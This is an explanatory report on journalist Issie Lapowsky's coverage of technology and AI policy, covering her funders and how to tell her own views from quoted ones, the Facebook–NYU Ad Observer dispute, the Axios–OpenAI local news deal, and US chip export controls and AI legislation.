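# Issie Lapowsky on AI and technology policy: recurring themes and stated views

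## Who Issie Lapowsky is and how her views can be known

Issie Lapowsky is an American journalist who writes about technology companies and Washington's efforts to govern them. She was a senior writer at WIRED, then chief correspondent at the technology news site Protocol, and is now an independent journalist based in Philadelphia. Omidyar Network, which funded her reporting in 2026, says in its biography *Issie Lapowsky* that she contributes often to The New York Times, Fast Company, Bloomberg Businessweek and Politico. She has also held a research fellowship at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and taught as an adjunct at New York University's publishing center. Her author pages at Columbia Journalism Review and Tech Policy Press, both titled *Issie Lapowsky*, add WIRED and The Atlantic to her outlets.

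Lapowsky is a reporter, and reporters seldom argue for their own opinions. That makes her views easy to get wrong. Someone who remembers a vivid line from one of her articles may mistake an interviewee's opinion for hers, perhaps even that of an interviewee she doubted.

### From Facebook to AI

Her subjects have shifted over about nine years, roughly as follows.

- December 2017 to November 2018, at WIRED. Facebook, misinformation and Congress dominated her work. WNYC's *Issie Lapowsky appears in the following*, a New York radio station's list of her appearances, has her on air about bots in government comment processes, the Trump campaign's Facebook advertising, and Cambridge Analytica, the campaign consultancy that improperly obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users.
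- July 2018, at WIRED. She profiled Jonathan Albright, a media scholar who had uncovered a large political misinformation campaign. The profile is the first entry in Longform's *Issie Lapowsky*, a short list of her magazine features.
- Spring 2021, at Protocol. She covered the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter as they testified before Congress, and reported on how technology companies handled far-right extremism.
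- May 2025, independent. She wrote for Bloomberg about "AI slop", the mass of cheap machine-made material online, and interviewed the author of a book on Apple's dependence on China for Vanity Fair.
- January 2026. She began a six-month funded residency to report on AI and power.
- August 2026. She published Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), about a deal between the news company Axios and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

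She also covered chips in the later period. She profiled Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

Lapowsky turned to AI gradually, and she never covered only technology. In 2025 she also wrote about women who had not benefited from prison resentencing laws, tiny homes for survivors of the Maui wildfires, and trouble inside ActBlue, the Democratic Party's main fundraising platform.

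Disputes about AI now use several terms from the years Lapowsky spent covering social media. *Content moderation* means a platform's decisions about which user posts to remove, limit or leave up. *Trust and safety* teams write and enforce a company's rules against abuse of its products. *Self-regulation* is the wider arrangement in which companies set and enforce their own rules and no outside body can compel them. A platform can ban a certain kind of post in January and drop the ban in June, and its users can complain but cannot make it keep the ban.

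*Section 230* is the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but, in most cases, not Facebook. The law was part of the Communications Decency Act. Techdirt recounts that the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency provisions in June 1997 but left Section 230 standing, and that the section became more important about a decade later with the rise of Facebook. Section 230 also protects services that take posts down, so a platform can moderate heavily or hardly at all with little legal risk. Proposals to reform it have therefore been a large part of the debate over self-regulation.

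### Who has paid for her recent work

Two organizations have supported her reporting in 2026, and both facts are public.

The larger arrangement was with Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. On January 15, Omidyar Network (2026) named her one of nine Reporters in Residence, the largest class since the program started in 2023, and gave her subject as the ways AI is shaping society and "how power is exercised in the AI era". Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, the call for applications, had set out the terms. Each reporter would receive $8,000 a month from mid-January to mid-July plus $2,000 for travel, a total of $50,000, and have access to the organization's staff, grantees and partners. In return, reporters would publish about one piece a month on their core topic, attend at least one gathering and check in with the staff about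 twice a month. Omidyar Network would have no editorial discretion over the work, a term it repeated when it announced the class.

The funder, Omidyar Network, has its own policy aims. Its *Governance of Tech* describes supporting antitrust enforcement against abusive monopolies and backing groups that challenge "the concentration of tech power" through legislation and enforcement in Washington, the states and Europe. AP, reporting on a change of leadership there in March 2026, called it left-leaning and one of the best-financed organizations trying to loosen Silicon Valley's grip on AI. Omidyar Network's call for applications gave priority to beats that overlapped with its interests, including market concentration, worker power and the governance of technology.

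The second supporter is the Craig Newmark Center for Journalism Ethics and Security, which Columbia Journalism Review credits at the end of the Axios article. The magazine names no other funder for the article, which came out on August 13, about a month after the residency was due to end. Omidyar Network lists Lapowsky as a past reporter on its program page, *Reporters in Residence Program*, but doesn't say which of her articles the stipend helped pay for.

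Neither the published terms nor the articles contain evidence that a funder shaped a story, and Lapowsky's interest in the power of technology companies began about eight years before the stipend. Her subject does overlap with the funder's aims, but this would also happen if the program picked reporters for their beats and influenced no one.

### Three kinds of evidence

An *own-voice statement* is a claim Lapowsky makes herself, in an article, interview or post, without attributing it to a source. For example, she writes in the Axios article that every media company faces "existential questions about the rise of AI". Because the claim is her own, it is fair to conclude that she thinks the stakes for the press are high. But we can't tell from it which remedy she favors, since a supporter of either lawsuits against AI companies or licensing deals could have written it.

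Lapowsky can express a view in her own voice with a single word. In October 2025 she posted that President Trump had given the Justice Department 180 days to report on "supposed fraud" at ActBlue, and that the deadline had passed with no report. She chose the word "supposed" herself, and it expresses her doubt about the fraud claim.

Headlines need more care because editors usually write them. Bloomberg ran her article on AI slop under the headline "Maybe AI Slop Is Killing the Internet, After All". That is a strong opinion even with the "maybe", and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Lapowsky unless she makes the same judgment in the article.

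A *quoted view* is a claim made by someone she interviews or cites. It is good evidence of what that person thinks and shows that she found the claim worth a reader's time, but it is not evidence that she agrees. Her May 2025 post about Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China* contains both her own view and a quoted one. Her own verdict is that the book "flips what we know about Apple and China on its head". She then uses the words "He argues" to attribute the book's main thesis to McGee, that Apple's huge investments in the country built China.

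The views Lapowsky paraphrases, like those she quotes, are attributed to other people. When she writes in her article on Axios that critics saw the deal as "a devil's bargain", the phrase may well be her own, but she attributes the judgment to the critics. Direct quotes are also subject to editing. Columbia Journalism Review later updated the article to clarify a quote from one of the people who had raised concerns about Axios's approach.

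*Story selection*, the choice of which subjects and people to cover, is the weakest of the three. Her 2018 profile of Albright suggests that she thought misinformation on the big platforms mattered and that his research deserved attention. It can't show that she accepted all of his findings, and it is even weaker evidence that she wanted Congress to act on them. A freelancer also publishes only the stories that editors agree to buy, so her published work reflects only part of her interests.

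The residency makes Lapowsky's choice of stories harder to interpret for 2026. Omidyar Network asked its reporters for about one piece a month on their core topic, so a run of AI stories between January and July reflects that agreement as well as her own preference. But applicants had to describe in detail the stories they hoped to cover, and reporters developed and pitched their own pieces. Her choice to cover AI and power for half a year is therefore some evidence of what she thinks is important, though little evidence of what she thinks governments or companies should do.

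### Interviews and social media posts

Interviews with Lapowsky, where she could state her views in her own voice, are few, and the ones that touch on policy are old.

The most relevant source is a spring 2021 episode of the Lawfare podcast, which Brookings' *Issie Lapowsky on congressional oversight of Big Tech* (2021) lists under April 2. Evelyn Douek, a scholar of online speech law, and Quinta Jurecic, then an editor at Lawfare, questioned Lapowsky about a hearing the week before, at which the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter. It was the first time the companies had testified in Congress since the January 6 attack on the Capitol. They also discussed Section 230 reform, the experience of reporting on technology, and her work on why companies had struggled to address far-right extremism in the United States as opposed to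 Islamist extremism.

Lawfare's written summary lists subjects but none of her conclusions. Its one criticism, that members of Congress had awkwardly forced the executives to answer complicated questions with yes or no, is Lawfare's own. She may have made the same complaint on air, but the summary doesn't prove it.

Her seven appearances on WNYC in 2017 and 2018 raise a similar problem. The station says the first, titled "Public Comment Is Broken", is about how bots give officials "cover to ignore citizens". That is a pointed claim about government, but a producer may have written it. For her September 2018 appearance, after Facebook and Twitter testified on Capitol Hill, the station's description offers only "the biggest takeaways". These entries are better evidence of what she was covering, and of what a general audience wanted explained, than of what she believed.

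A third interview, Coffee with Journalist's *Issie Lapowsky, Protocol* (2021), is about her craft, including who brings her the best stories and how many follow-up messages a reporter will tolerate. The hosts also mention her earlier work for CBS and the business magazine Inc. The interview gives no information about her politics or her view of regulation.

On social media she mostly shares journalism. A copy of her Bluesky account, issielapowsky.bsky.social, contains 12 posts she wrote and 13 reposts from late April to late November 2025. Six of the posts she wrote promote her own stories. The others include one sharing a friend's investigation of political advertising on YouTube, a joke about the White House's LinkedIn picture and a request for advice about a neighbor who anonymously objected to her child's basketball.

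She does state her opinions publicly. In a June 2025 post, she called a New York Times interview "nonsensical" from start to finish and said the two men in it would not admit that they had lost track of each other's meaning. In July, she introduced an essay-like story for the same newspaper by recalling that working from home with a small child during the pandemic had been both hard and happy. Neither post takes a position on technology policy.

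The reposts lean toward stories critical of the Trump administration, including a WIRED investigation of the government's collection of migrant children's DNA. But reposting is a form of story selection that takes little effort and doesn't commit her to any particular view.

Only two posts on the account are directly about AI, and both are reposts of people praising her Bloomberg article on AI slop, one of whom is quoted in it as a source. None of the 12 posts she wrote herself mentions AI. No interview, panel or post has been found, on X, LinkedIn or elsewhere, in which she gives her own view on AI regulation or on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control. Her views on AI therefore have to be drawn from her articles, chiefly from the sentences she doesn't attribute to anyone else.

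## Can technology companies police themselves? From social media to AI

Two of Lapowsky's subjects bear most directly on self-regulation. At Protocol in 2021, she covered Facebook's dispute with New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In August 2026, she wrote about OpenAI's deal to pay for new local newsletters at Axios, which regularly covers OpenAI. In both stories, a technology company controls data or money that its possible critics need.

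Together, the stories give reason to doubt that companies can police themselves. Lapowsky reports the facts and adds a few pointed sentences of her own, but most of the broad conclusions come from other people.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook publishes an archive of its political ads, the Ad Library. Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student in computer science at New York University, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor there, wanted to know more than the archive showed, above all whom the advertisers were trying to reach. With colleagues, they built Ad Observer, a browser extension for volunteers. When a volunteer looked at Facebook, the extension recorded the political ads on the page and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them, then sent the anonymized data to the researchers. The team posted its results on a public website, Ad Observatory, and reporters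 from Wisconsin to Florida used them for election stories.

Facebook says it warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the extension launched, that the tool would break Facebook's rules. It sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks before that year's presidential election. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, the letter also demanded that the team take down its earlier results. Facebook set a deadline of November 30 but took no action when it passed, and kept negotiating for months. On August 3, 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts.

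That stopped the extension, and Edelson said it also cut off her access to the Ad Library's data and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread. She said more than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost the data they had been getting through her team. The Knight Institute, whose lawyers represented her and McCoy, said Facebook acted hours after Edelson told the company her team was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack. The timing looks bad but proves little about motive, because Facebook had been threatening to act for more than nine months.

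Facebook's stated reason was privacy. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021), a post on the company's blog, product management director Mike Clark accused the team of "unauthorized scraping" (automatically copying data from web pages). He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and gathered data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. He also linked the decision to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that had fined Facebook $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

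Lapowsky herself disputed this. In a Protocol passage reproduced in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021), she wrote that the accusation "evokes the worst of the Cambridge Analytica scraping scandal" but "leaves out key details". She explained that the users who had not consented "aren't private users: they're advertisers", and that their ads were already public and stored in Facebook's own archive. She was accusing Facebook of misleading people about the facts, and she proposed no remedy in the passage. The call for legislation that followed came only from David Carroll, an academic who had taken Cambridge Analytica to court in Britain.

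Her sentence may be slightly too strong, since some of the users concerned may not have been advertisers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* describes Protocol's point more cautiously, saying that most of them were advertisers by Facebook's own account.

Lapowsky had learned about the advertisers five months earlier, while reporting Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs* (2021), a feature about how technology companies treat the academics who study them. Facebook told her that the Ad Observer team was scraping data from users without their consent and publishing it for anyone to download. When Lapowsky asked Edelson about this, she panicked and said that, if true, "this is my nightmare". Lapowsky wrote that she felt partly to blame. It became clear only later that Facebook was counting advertisers as users. So months after Facebook ordered Edelson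 to comply with its rule, she hadn't understood that it protected advertisers too.

The same feature contains the best defense of Facebook. Stephen Downes, who summarized it on his website, noted that Lapowsky tried to balance the platforms' interests and quoted her reminder of what the Cambridge Analytica scandal had cost the company. That scandal also began with an academic's app. Facebook paid $5 billion over one researcher's misuse of data, so it has good reason to ban scraping by all researchers, including careful ones.

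But it was possible to tell a careful project from a careless one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed Ad Observer's code before recommending it, and said Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water". Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, asked why Facebook had not enforced the same policy against other browser extensions, but under self-regulation Facebook could ignore both him and Mozilla.

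Facebook did offer the researchers other data. Clark wrote that it was a privacy-protected set on how advertisers targeted people in the 2020 election, that it was more comprehensive than their own, and that they declined to use it. Edelson had told Protocol before the ban that Facebook refused to reveal how advertisers targeted specific users. These accounts conflict, but even a generous data set wouldn't have helped researchers find political ads that Facebook had missed if it included only the ads the company had labeled as political. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia praised Ad Observer for exposing political ads that Facebook had improperly left out of the Ad Library.

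The dispute also affected people who weren't involved in it. Rebekah Tromble, who directed an institute on data and democracy at George Washington University, told Lapowsky that the law should protect researchers who scrape data while respecting users' privacy. Yet she said her own institute could not pay for tools based on scraping because of its obligations to the university and its funders. Her account suggests that the platforms' rules prevent some research from starting.

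Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, who was running the FTC's consumer protection bureau, contradicted Facebook's legal argument in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021). Levine wrote that it was inaccurate to suggest that the FTC's order required the company to act against the researchers. Facebook had already admitted this. He added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and complained that Facebook had broken a commitment to contact the agency first. But he also wrote that it was "not our role" to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and outsiders, which left the decision with Facebook.

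### The link to AI

Some people who made and enforced rules for social media later did the same work for AI. The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down* reports that Dave Willner led trust and safety at Facebook and Airbnb before doing so at OpenAI for a year and a half. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* argues that staff at social media companies have for years faced many of the same obstacles that now stand in the way of safe AI.

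Neither of these is evidence of what Lapowsky thinks. Her Axios article doesn't mention Facebook or content moderation, but like her earlier reporting, it examines the relationship between a powerful technology company and people whose work includes scrutinizing it. The company in her 2021 reporting cut those people off, while the one in her 2026 article was paying them.

### The Axios and OpenAI deal

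OpenAI and Axios announced their partnership in January 2025. OpenAI would pay for Axios to expand into Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama (Axios, 2025), and ChatGPT would answer users' questions with attributed summaries, quotes and links from Axios stories. OpenAI already had ties to 19 news publishers and organizations, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), but it had never directly funded newsrooms. In 2019, Google had similarly paid for three local newsrooms run by the newspaper company McClatchy.

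Lapowsky reports in Columbia Journalism Review that OpenAI's three-year deal with Axios covered 13 newsletters by August 2026. OpenAI pays the newsletters' startup costs, including staff, and gives Axios employees free credits for the business version of its tools. In return, Axios lets OpenAI use its free, published coverage as training data.

OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. Lapowsky writes, without attributing the point, that the company "needed the information local news produces". By OpenAI's count, Americans were sending ChatGPT a million prompts a week about local news, and a chatbot can provide little local news if nobody is reporting it. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, suggested a second motive to her: "They need some wins."

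Lapowsky's most damaging findings are about what Axios and OpenAI don't disclose. Neither company would tell her how much OpenAI is paying or whether the deal prevents Axios from suing OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the terms were confidential. Axios doesn't mention the deal in its local job listings or in most of its coverage of OpenAI, except in stories about media deals. Lapowsky reports these omissions in her own voice but doesn't call them wrong. An anonymous Axios employee told her that the lack of transparency had contributed to unease among reporters.

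She also asked VandeHei about conflicts of interest. He said the contract was "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. He argued that readers could decide whether the coverage was biased, and that "the market will set the relationship." But readers can't take OpenAI's payment into account if they don't know about it, and Axios usually doesn't disclose it. Lapowsky leaves her own readers to make that connection. She also reports evidence in Axios's favor, including its continued coverage of ChatGPT's alleged role in teenage suicides and of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. In cities where OpenAI helped fund local coverage, Axios reporters have written about fights over data centers.

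The broadest objection comes from Matt Pearce, policy director of Rebuild Local News, a coalition whose member organizations represent more than 3,000 newsrooms. Pearce called private deals with AI companies a "collective action" problem, in which choices that are sensible for each newsroom leave newsrooms as a whole worse off. A deal is often better for a single newsroom than a lawsuit, which is slow and expensive and might fail. But Pearce said a private deal "benefits you but no one else". A court victory or a new law could establish that AI companies must pay everyone whose work they use, and each newsroom that settles privately has less reason to fight for one.

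VandeHei concedes much of this. He told Lapowsky that he hopes for a general system of compensation, perhaps from Congress or the courts, but that Axios was poorly placed to fight for one because it is young and gives most of its stories away. He described the deal as an ordinary sale that you accept if the price is fair. Before the deal, as Nieman Lab recalled, he had complained to New York magazine about "the welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money". A sale at a fair price would be consistent with that complaint, but because the price is secret, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the deal was a fair sale or a subsidy.

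Lapowsky is also cautious about the claim that the deal will rescue local news. Researchers usually call a place with little or no local reporting a news desert. None of the four starter cities fits that description, except possibly Huntsville, which has no daily newspaper. VandeHei told her that serving such places would be "the Holy Grail" but that Axios first had to make the business work in established markets. Axios's local newsletters have more than two million subscribers but don't yet make a profit.

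The article's structure shows that it is more than a simple indictment, however. It opens and closes with Robert Sanchez, a 49-year-old journalist who took one of the jobs that OpenAI's money created. Lapowsky writes that the listing looked to him like "a life raft". He now writes two newsletters alone, covering two Colorado counties that are together larger than Rhode Island, while rival outlets have several reporters in the same area.

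In the closing scene, Sanchez is working on a story about AI in policing. He has ChatGPT help draft a request under Colorado's open records law and find the right official to send it to. Then he runs the draft through a legal filter that Axios built to make a refusal less likely. When the documents arrive, he uses ChatGPT to compare them with his request and finds that three files are missing. ChatGPT drafts a second letter, and he has the files by the end of the day.

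Lapowsky ends the article with a scene in which OpenAI's product helps a reporter hold a government agency to account, rather than with Pearce or the anonymous employee. This single anecdote doesn't address the questions of secrecy or payment, but it is strong evidence against reading the article as a polemic.

Others interpreted the same facts differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* weighed both sides and called Sanchez the strongest argument for the deal. Its main concern was the secrecy over Axios's right to sue, which it described as "the difference between a licensing deal and the settlement of a case nobody filed". It also pointed out that four days before Lapowsky's article appeared, VandeHei had written that he could see ahead with confidence for "six weeks tops", an awkward statement from a chief executive who was hiring people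 on the basis of a three-year deal.

In *Axios Partners With OpenAI to “Automate” Local Journalism*, written for the technology site Futurism, Joe Wilkins (2026) was much more hostile and alleged a major conflict of interest. He also went further than Lapowsky's article, which was his source. He reported that OpenAI would get all of Axios's content, whereas Lapowsky had written that it could train on the free, published coverage. His headline refers to automating journalism, although VandeHei had asked whether AI could automate everything "other than the journalist and the journalism itself". Anyone who knows Lapowsky's article only through Wilkins will think she is more hostile to the deal than she is.

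### Does voluntary conduct work without outside power?

Voluntary conduct did some good in both stories. Facebook gave the public an archive of political ads, and Axios has kept publishing critical stories about OpenAI without a contract clause to protect its independence. But when openness conflicted with the company's interests or its reading of the rules, the company made the decision and outsiders could only object. Three senators criticized Facebook's ban, and a federal official rejected the legal argument for it within two days, but even they could not order Facebook to restore the accounts.

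VandeHei co-founded both Politico and Axios, and the contrast between them also suggests that outside power can limit how managers use AI. Politico's staff have a union, which won an arbitration case that shut down two AI tools, as The Next Web reports. Managers had to accept the ruling whether or not they agreed with it. Axios has no union, and VandeHei has said its employees were told early on "that you don't have a choice" about embracing AI. Lapowsky draws this contrast herself, noting that workers at newsrooms such as Politico had "successfully fought back against controversial uses of AI". The Politico case concerned a newsroom's use of AI, not an AI company's conduct, so it supports the general point about outside power more than it supports any particular law.

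Skepticism about self-regulation doesn't justify every regulation, because a rule that covers only one of two competing interests can give a company a respectable reason to neglect the other. Facebook cited the FTC's order, which was backed by a $5 billion fine, as a reason to shut out the researchers. The order pushed the company to guard data closely, but no equally strong rule pushed it to let qualified outsiders in. Tromble's proposal would fill that gap by giving careful researchers legal protection.

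There is a serious argument, based partly on Lapowsky's own reporting, that AI companies will behave better than social media companies did. Facebook could do without the researchers who studied its ads, but OpenAI needs a steady supply of new reporting, which gives publishers bargaining power. AI companies are also more exposed to lawsuits. Section 230 covers what users post, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so the company has a weaker claim to its protection. Publishers can also sue over training data, as The New York Times and several local newspapers have. These pressures give AI companies practical reasons to treat publishers fairly, even without a regulator's oversight.

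This is a good reason not to assume that AI will repeat the history of social media. It is a weaker defense of self-regulation, because much of the pressure involved comes from the courts, which are outside the industry. AI is also harder to observe in one important way, because a browser extension could record the ads that Facebook showed volunteers but can't record what went into a model's training.

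Private deals can also weaken the pressure from courts. If Axios has given up its right to sue, one fewer publisher can take OpenAI to court, and the others can't tell whether OpenAI was paying for that. Pearce's objection would then apply to enforcement as well as money, because each publisher that signs such a clause makes it slightly less likely that a court will ever decide what AI companies owe the rest.

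## Washington's slow response to technology, and where it moved fast

In the years when Lapowsky covered Congress and social media, members of Congress questioned technology executives far more often than they passed technology laws. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which she covered for WIRED, is an early example. Mark Zuckerberg was facing questions in Congress within weeks, according to *Cambridge Analytica*, an account from AEI, a conservative think tank. By June 2018, California had passed the country's first comprehensive state privacy law, which named Cambridge Analytica as the event that prompted it. Congress passed no national equivalent that year or for several years afterward. The heaviest federal penalty, the $5 billion fine, came from the FTC, which already had the power to impose it.

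Lapowsky covered the scandal closely, but when she brought it up again at Protocol in 2021, she was criticizing Facebook rather than concluding that Congress had failed.

### Many hearings, one law

The March 2021 hearing that Lapowsky discussed on Lawfare's *Tech CEOs Head Hill Again* followed the same pattern. Nextgov's *Democrats and Republicans United in Big Tech Frustration* (2021) reports that lawmakers spent much of it asking yes-or-no questions, including whether the platforms bore any responsibility for the attack on the Capitol and whether each executive believed that COVID-19 vaccines work. The vaccine question is easy to answer in one word, but the answer could not lead to a law. Nextgov reported that both parties were frustrated with the companies, but that it remained unclear what they would do about Section 230.

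Members of the 2019–2020 Congress introduced more than 25 bills to amend or repeal Section 230, according to Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform*, and the next Congress was keeping pace. One of the later bills would have let people sue websites over certain content that the sites had boosted. Yet several years into the "techlash", the public backlash against technology companies, Lawfare counted only one law that Congress had passed on the subject, the 2018 act FOSTA, which removed Section 230's protection for some content related to sex trafficking.

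These counts support a criticism of Congress, but the criticism belongs to Brookings and Lawfare.

### The Supreme Court and online stalking

Her clearest story about the courts, Fast Company's *When is social media stalking illegal* (2023), is about a different danger, that a branch of government would act and make things worse. She wrote it that April, before the Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado*.

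Billy Counterman repeatedly sent messages to a woman's private and professional Facebook accounts over two years. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking, and he received a sentence of four and a half years. He appealed on the ground that his messages were not "true threats", which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The case then became a dispute about threats, specifically what prosecutors must prove about the sender's state of mind.

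Evelyn Douek, who had interviewed Lapowsky for Lawfare two years earlier, thought this was the wrong dispute. She told Fast Company that legislatures passed stalking laws because stalkers do harm and "very often they don't make explicit threats". In her view, Counterman's relentless, unwanted messages were punishable even if none of them contained a threatening word. She said a ruling for him could undermine laws that were already hard to enforce, which "would be very scary". The warning is Douek's rather than Lapowsky's, and Douek was not neutral, having coauthored a brief to the Court in the case.

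In June 2023, the Court took a middle course and held that prosecutors must show recklessness. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) quotes the ruling as requiring that the defendant "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his messages as threatening violence. The Court reasoned that people who fear prosecution for an innocent remark may also keep quiet about things they have a right to say. Recklessness is easier to prove than an intention to threaten, so the ruling made prosecution less difficult than it might have. But the Court still treated the case as one about threats, which was Douek's main complaint.

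### Jake Sullivan and the chip controls

In October 2024, WIRED published Lapowsky's profile of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan played a leading part in the *export controls* of October 2022, a large step that Washington took quickly. These government limits on selling certain technology abroad aimed to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run powerful AI models.

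The controls worked at several points in the supply chain.

1. Companies needed a license to sell China chips above a set level of performance. The limit caught Nvidia's best AI chips.
2. The rules also reached chips made outside the United States if the factories used American technology, as nearly all advanced factories do. Otherwise, a Chinese buyer could simply have ordered the same chip from Taiwan.
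3. Chinese factories lost access to American equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not easily replace what it could no longer buy.
4. Americans needed permission to help Chinese factories make such chips, even if they worked for a foreign company.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China that fell within the limits, and a year later the administration tightened the rules to cover those too. The administration also negotiated with allies, whose companies make some of the machines that chip factories need.

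Sullivan's slogan for the policy was "small yard, high fence". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing the controls with those of the Cold War, explains this as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while broader trade with China continued. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes another aim, which was to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI. Sullivan had gone further in a speech three weeks before the controls came out, saying that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

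In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the former national security adviser said he had expected the intersection of technology and national security to be "defining". The White House therefore created a new directorate for it, and he made it his responsibility to stay on top of chip controls. He also saw himself as an advocate and designer of industrial policy at home, including on chips, which he considered unusual for someone in his job.

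One objection to the policy is that its restrictions were never as narrow as Sullivan's slogan, "small yard, high fence," implied. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), writing in a national security law journal, say that the United States "dropped an economic bomb on China". By their account, officials wanted to cut off the chips behind China's broader economy as well as those behind its military modernization and surveillance. The same chip can train a weapons system or a shopping assistant, so restricting it for the first use also restricts it for the second. Sullivan restricted a short list of products, but many industries depend on them.

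American chip companies objected to the controls because they stood to lose sales in one of their largest markets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to build rival chips. Supporters can reply that China was already trying to build them and that the restrictions on equipment make this harder. Which effect is larger depends on how long the restrictions last.

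Lapowsky's profile presents the policy as a contest with Sullivan at its center. The podcast TechStuff invited Sullivan on because of the article, and in the episode *Are the US and China in a Tech War* the host read out its headline, which calls him "the American who waged a tech war on China". The host then read a line about China racing to become the world's technological superpower, "not if Jake Sullivan can help it". The headline presents the United States as the attacker, while in the second line it is defending its position. An editor may have written both, and neither shows that Lapowsky thought the controls were wise.

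The controls have since proved easier to loosen than Sullivan expected. In January 2025, he said in an interview from The Verge, reposted by techyes, that technology executives had "by and large" accepted them and that he wasn't worried about Trump making deals to relax them. That September, *Hard Then, Harder Now* still reported signs that Trump was expanding the controls. But Huang gradually persuaded Trump, who agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, with the U.S. government taking a 25 percent cut.

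### Is Washington slow only with American companies?

The chip controls show that Washington can keep up with technology. They also bound American companies and cost them money, so it is not quite accurate to say that Washington is slow only where rules would bind American companies. ChinaTalk, introducing Slesinger's account in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, found it remarkable that the restrictions happened at all when firms as powerful as Intel and Nvidia stood to lose.

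A better explanation is that Washington's speed depended on who had to agree. Congress had already given the president broad authority over exports, so the Commerce Department could issue the chip rules without a vote. A change to Section 230 has to pass both chambers, and a minority of senators can usually block it. The FTC's fine on Facebook fits this explanation. So does Trump's reversal on the H200, because a president who can impose a rule without Congress can usually drop it the same way.

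Congress's response also depends on a rule's purpose. It can move quickly when a foreign rival is involved. In March 2024, the House took eight days to pass a bill forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and Biden signed a version into law the next month. Congress has also imposed rules on American platforms when the harm was specific and had almost no defenders, as with FOSTA and the Take It Down Act of 2025. The latter requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

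Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a broad law governing how American technology companies treat people in the United States. This conclusion is narrower than the usual complaint about Washington. It is based on the legislative record, and Lapowsky is not known to have drawn it herself.

Washington has so far followed the same pattern with artificial intelligence. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reports that the provision was part of a huge budget bill, which passed 215 to 214, and that Congress itself had failed for years to pass meaningful AI legislation. The provision came from the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had questioned the three chief executives in 2021. By 2025 the committee had a Republican majority, and it approved the provision on party lines.

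In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By September, lawmakers were preparing another bill to override state laws, according to Carson (2025) in *A New Section 230*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the idea a second Section 230 because it would give the industry broad immunity with few safeguards. The comparison is only partly right, because the moratorium went beyond lawsuits and would have stopped states from enforcing many kinds of rules about AI itself. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

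Congress had still not passed a general AI law in June 2026, when *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) urged it to do so. Public opinion doesn't explain the delay. The security technologist Bruce Schneier cites an October survey in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation, and 57 percent of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all. He also names four Democrats who won Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Maine and Michigan in November after running against giveaways to technology billionaires.

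Such polls measure whether voters want rules in general, and voters who do may still disagree about any particular bill. Support is also spread across millions of people, while the companies a bill would regulate know exactly what it would cost them. The new senators may change some votes, but they will face the same procedures that stopped the Section 230 bills.

### The case for waiting

Many opponents of quick regulation think a slow Congress has served the country well. In Human Progress' *Digital Technology and the Regulatory State*, a podcast guest argues that America's light-touch approach let entrepreneurs create products nobody could have planned for. She remembers when drivers needed atlases and when MapQuest, an early website for directions, seemed marvelous. She also asks how much harder the pandemic would have been without the tools people used to work, study and see their families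 from home. A legislature writing detailed rules for the internet in the 1990s would have had to guess at these developments.

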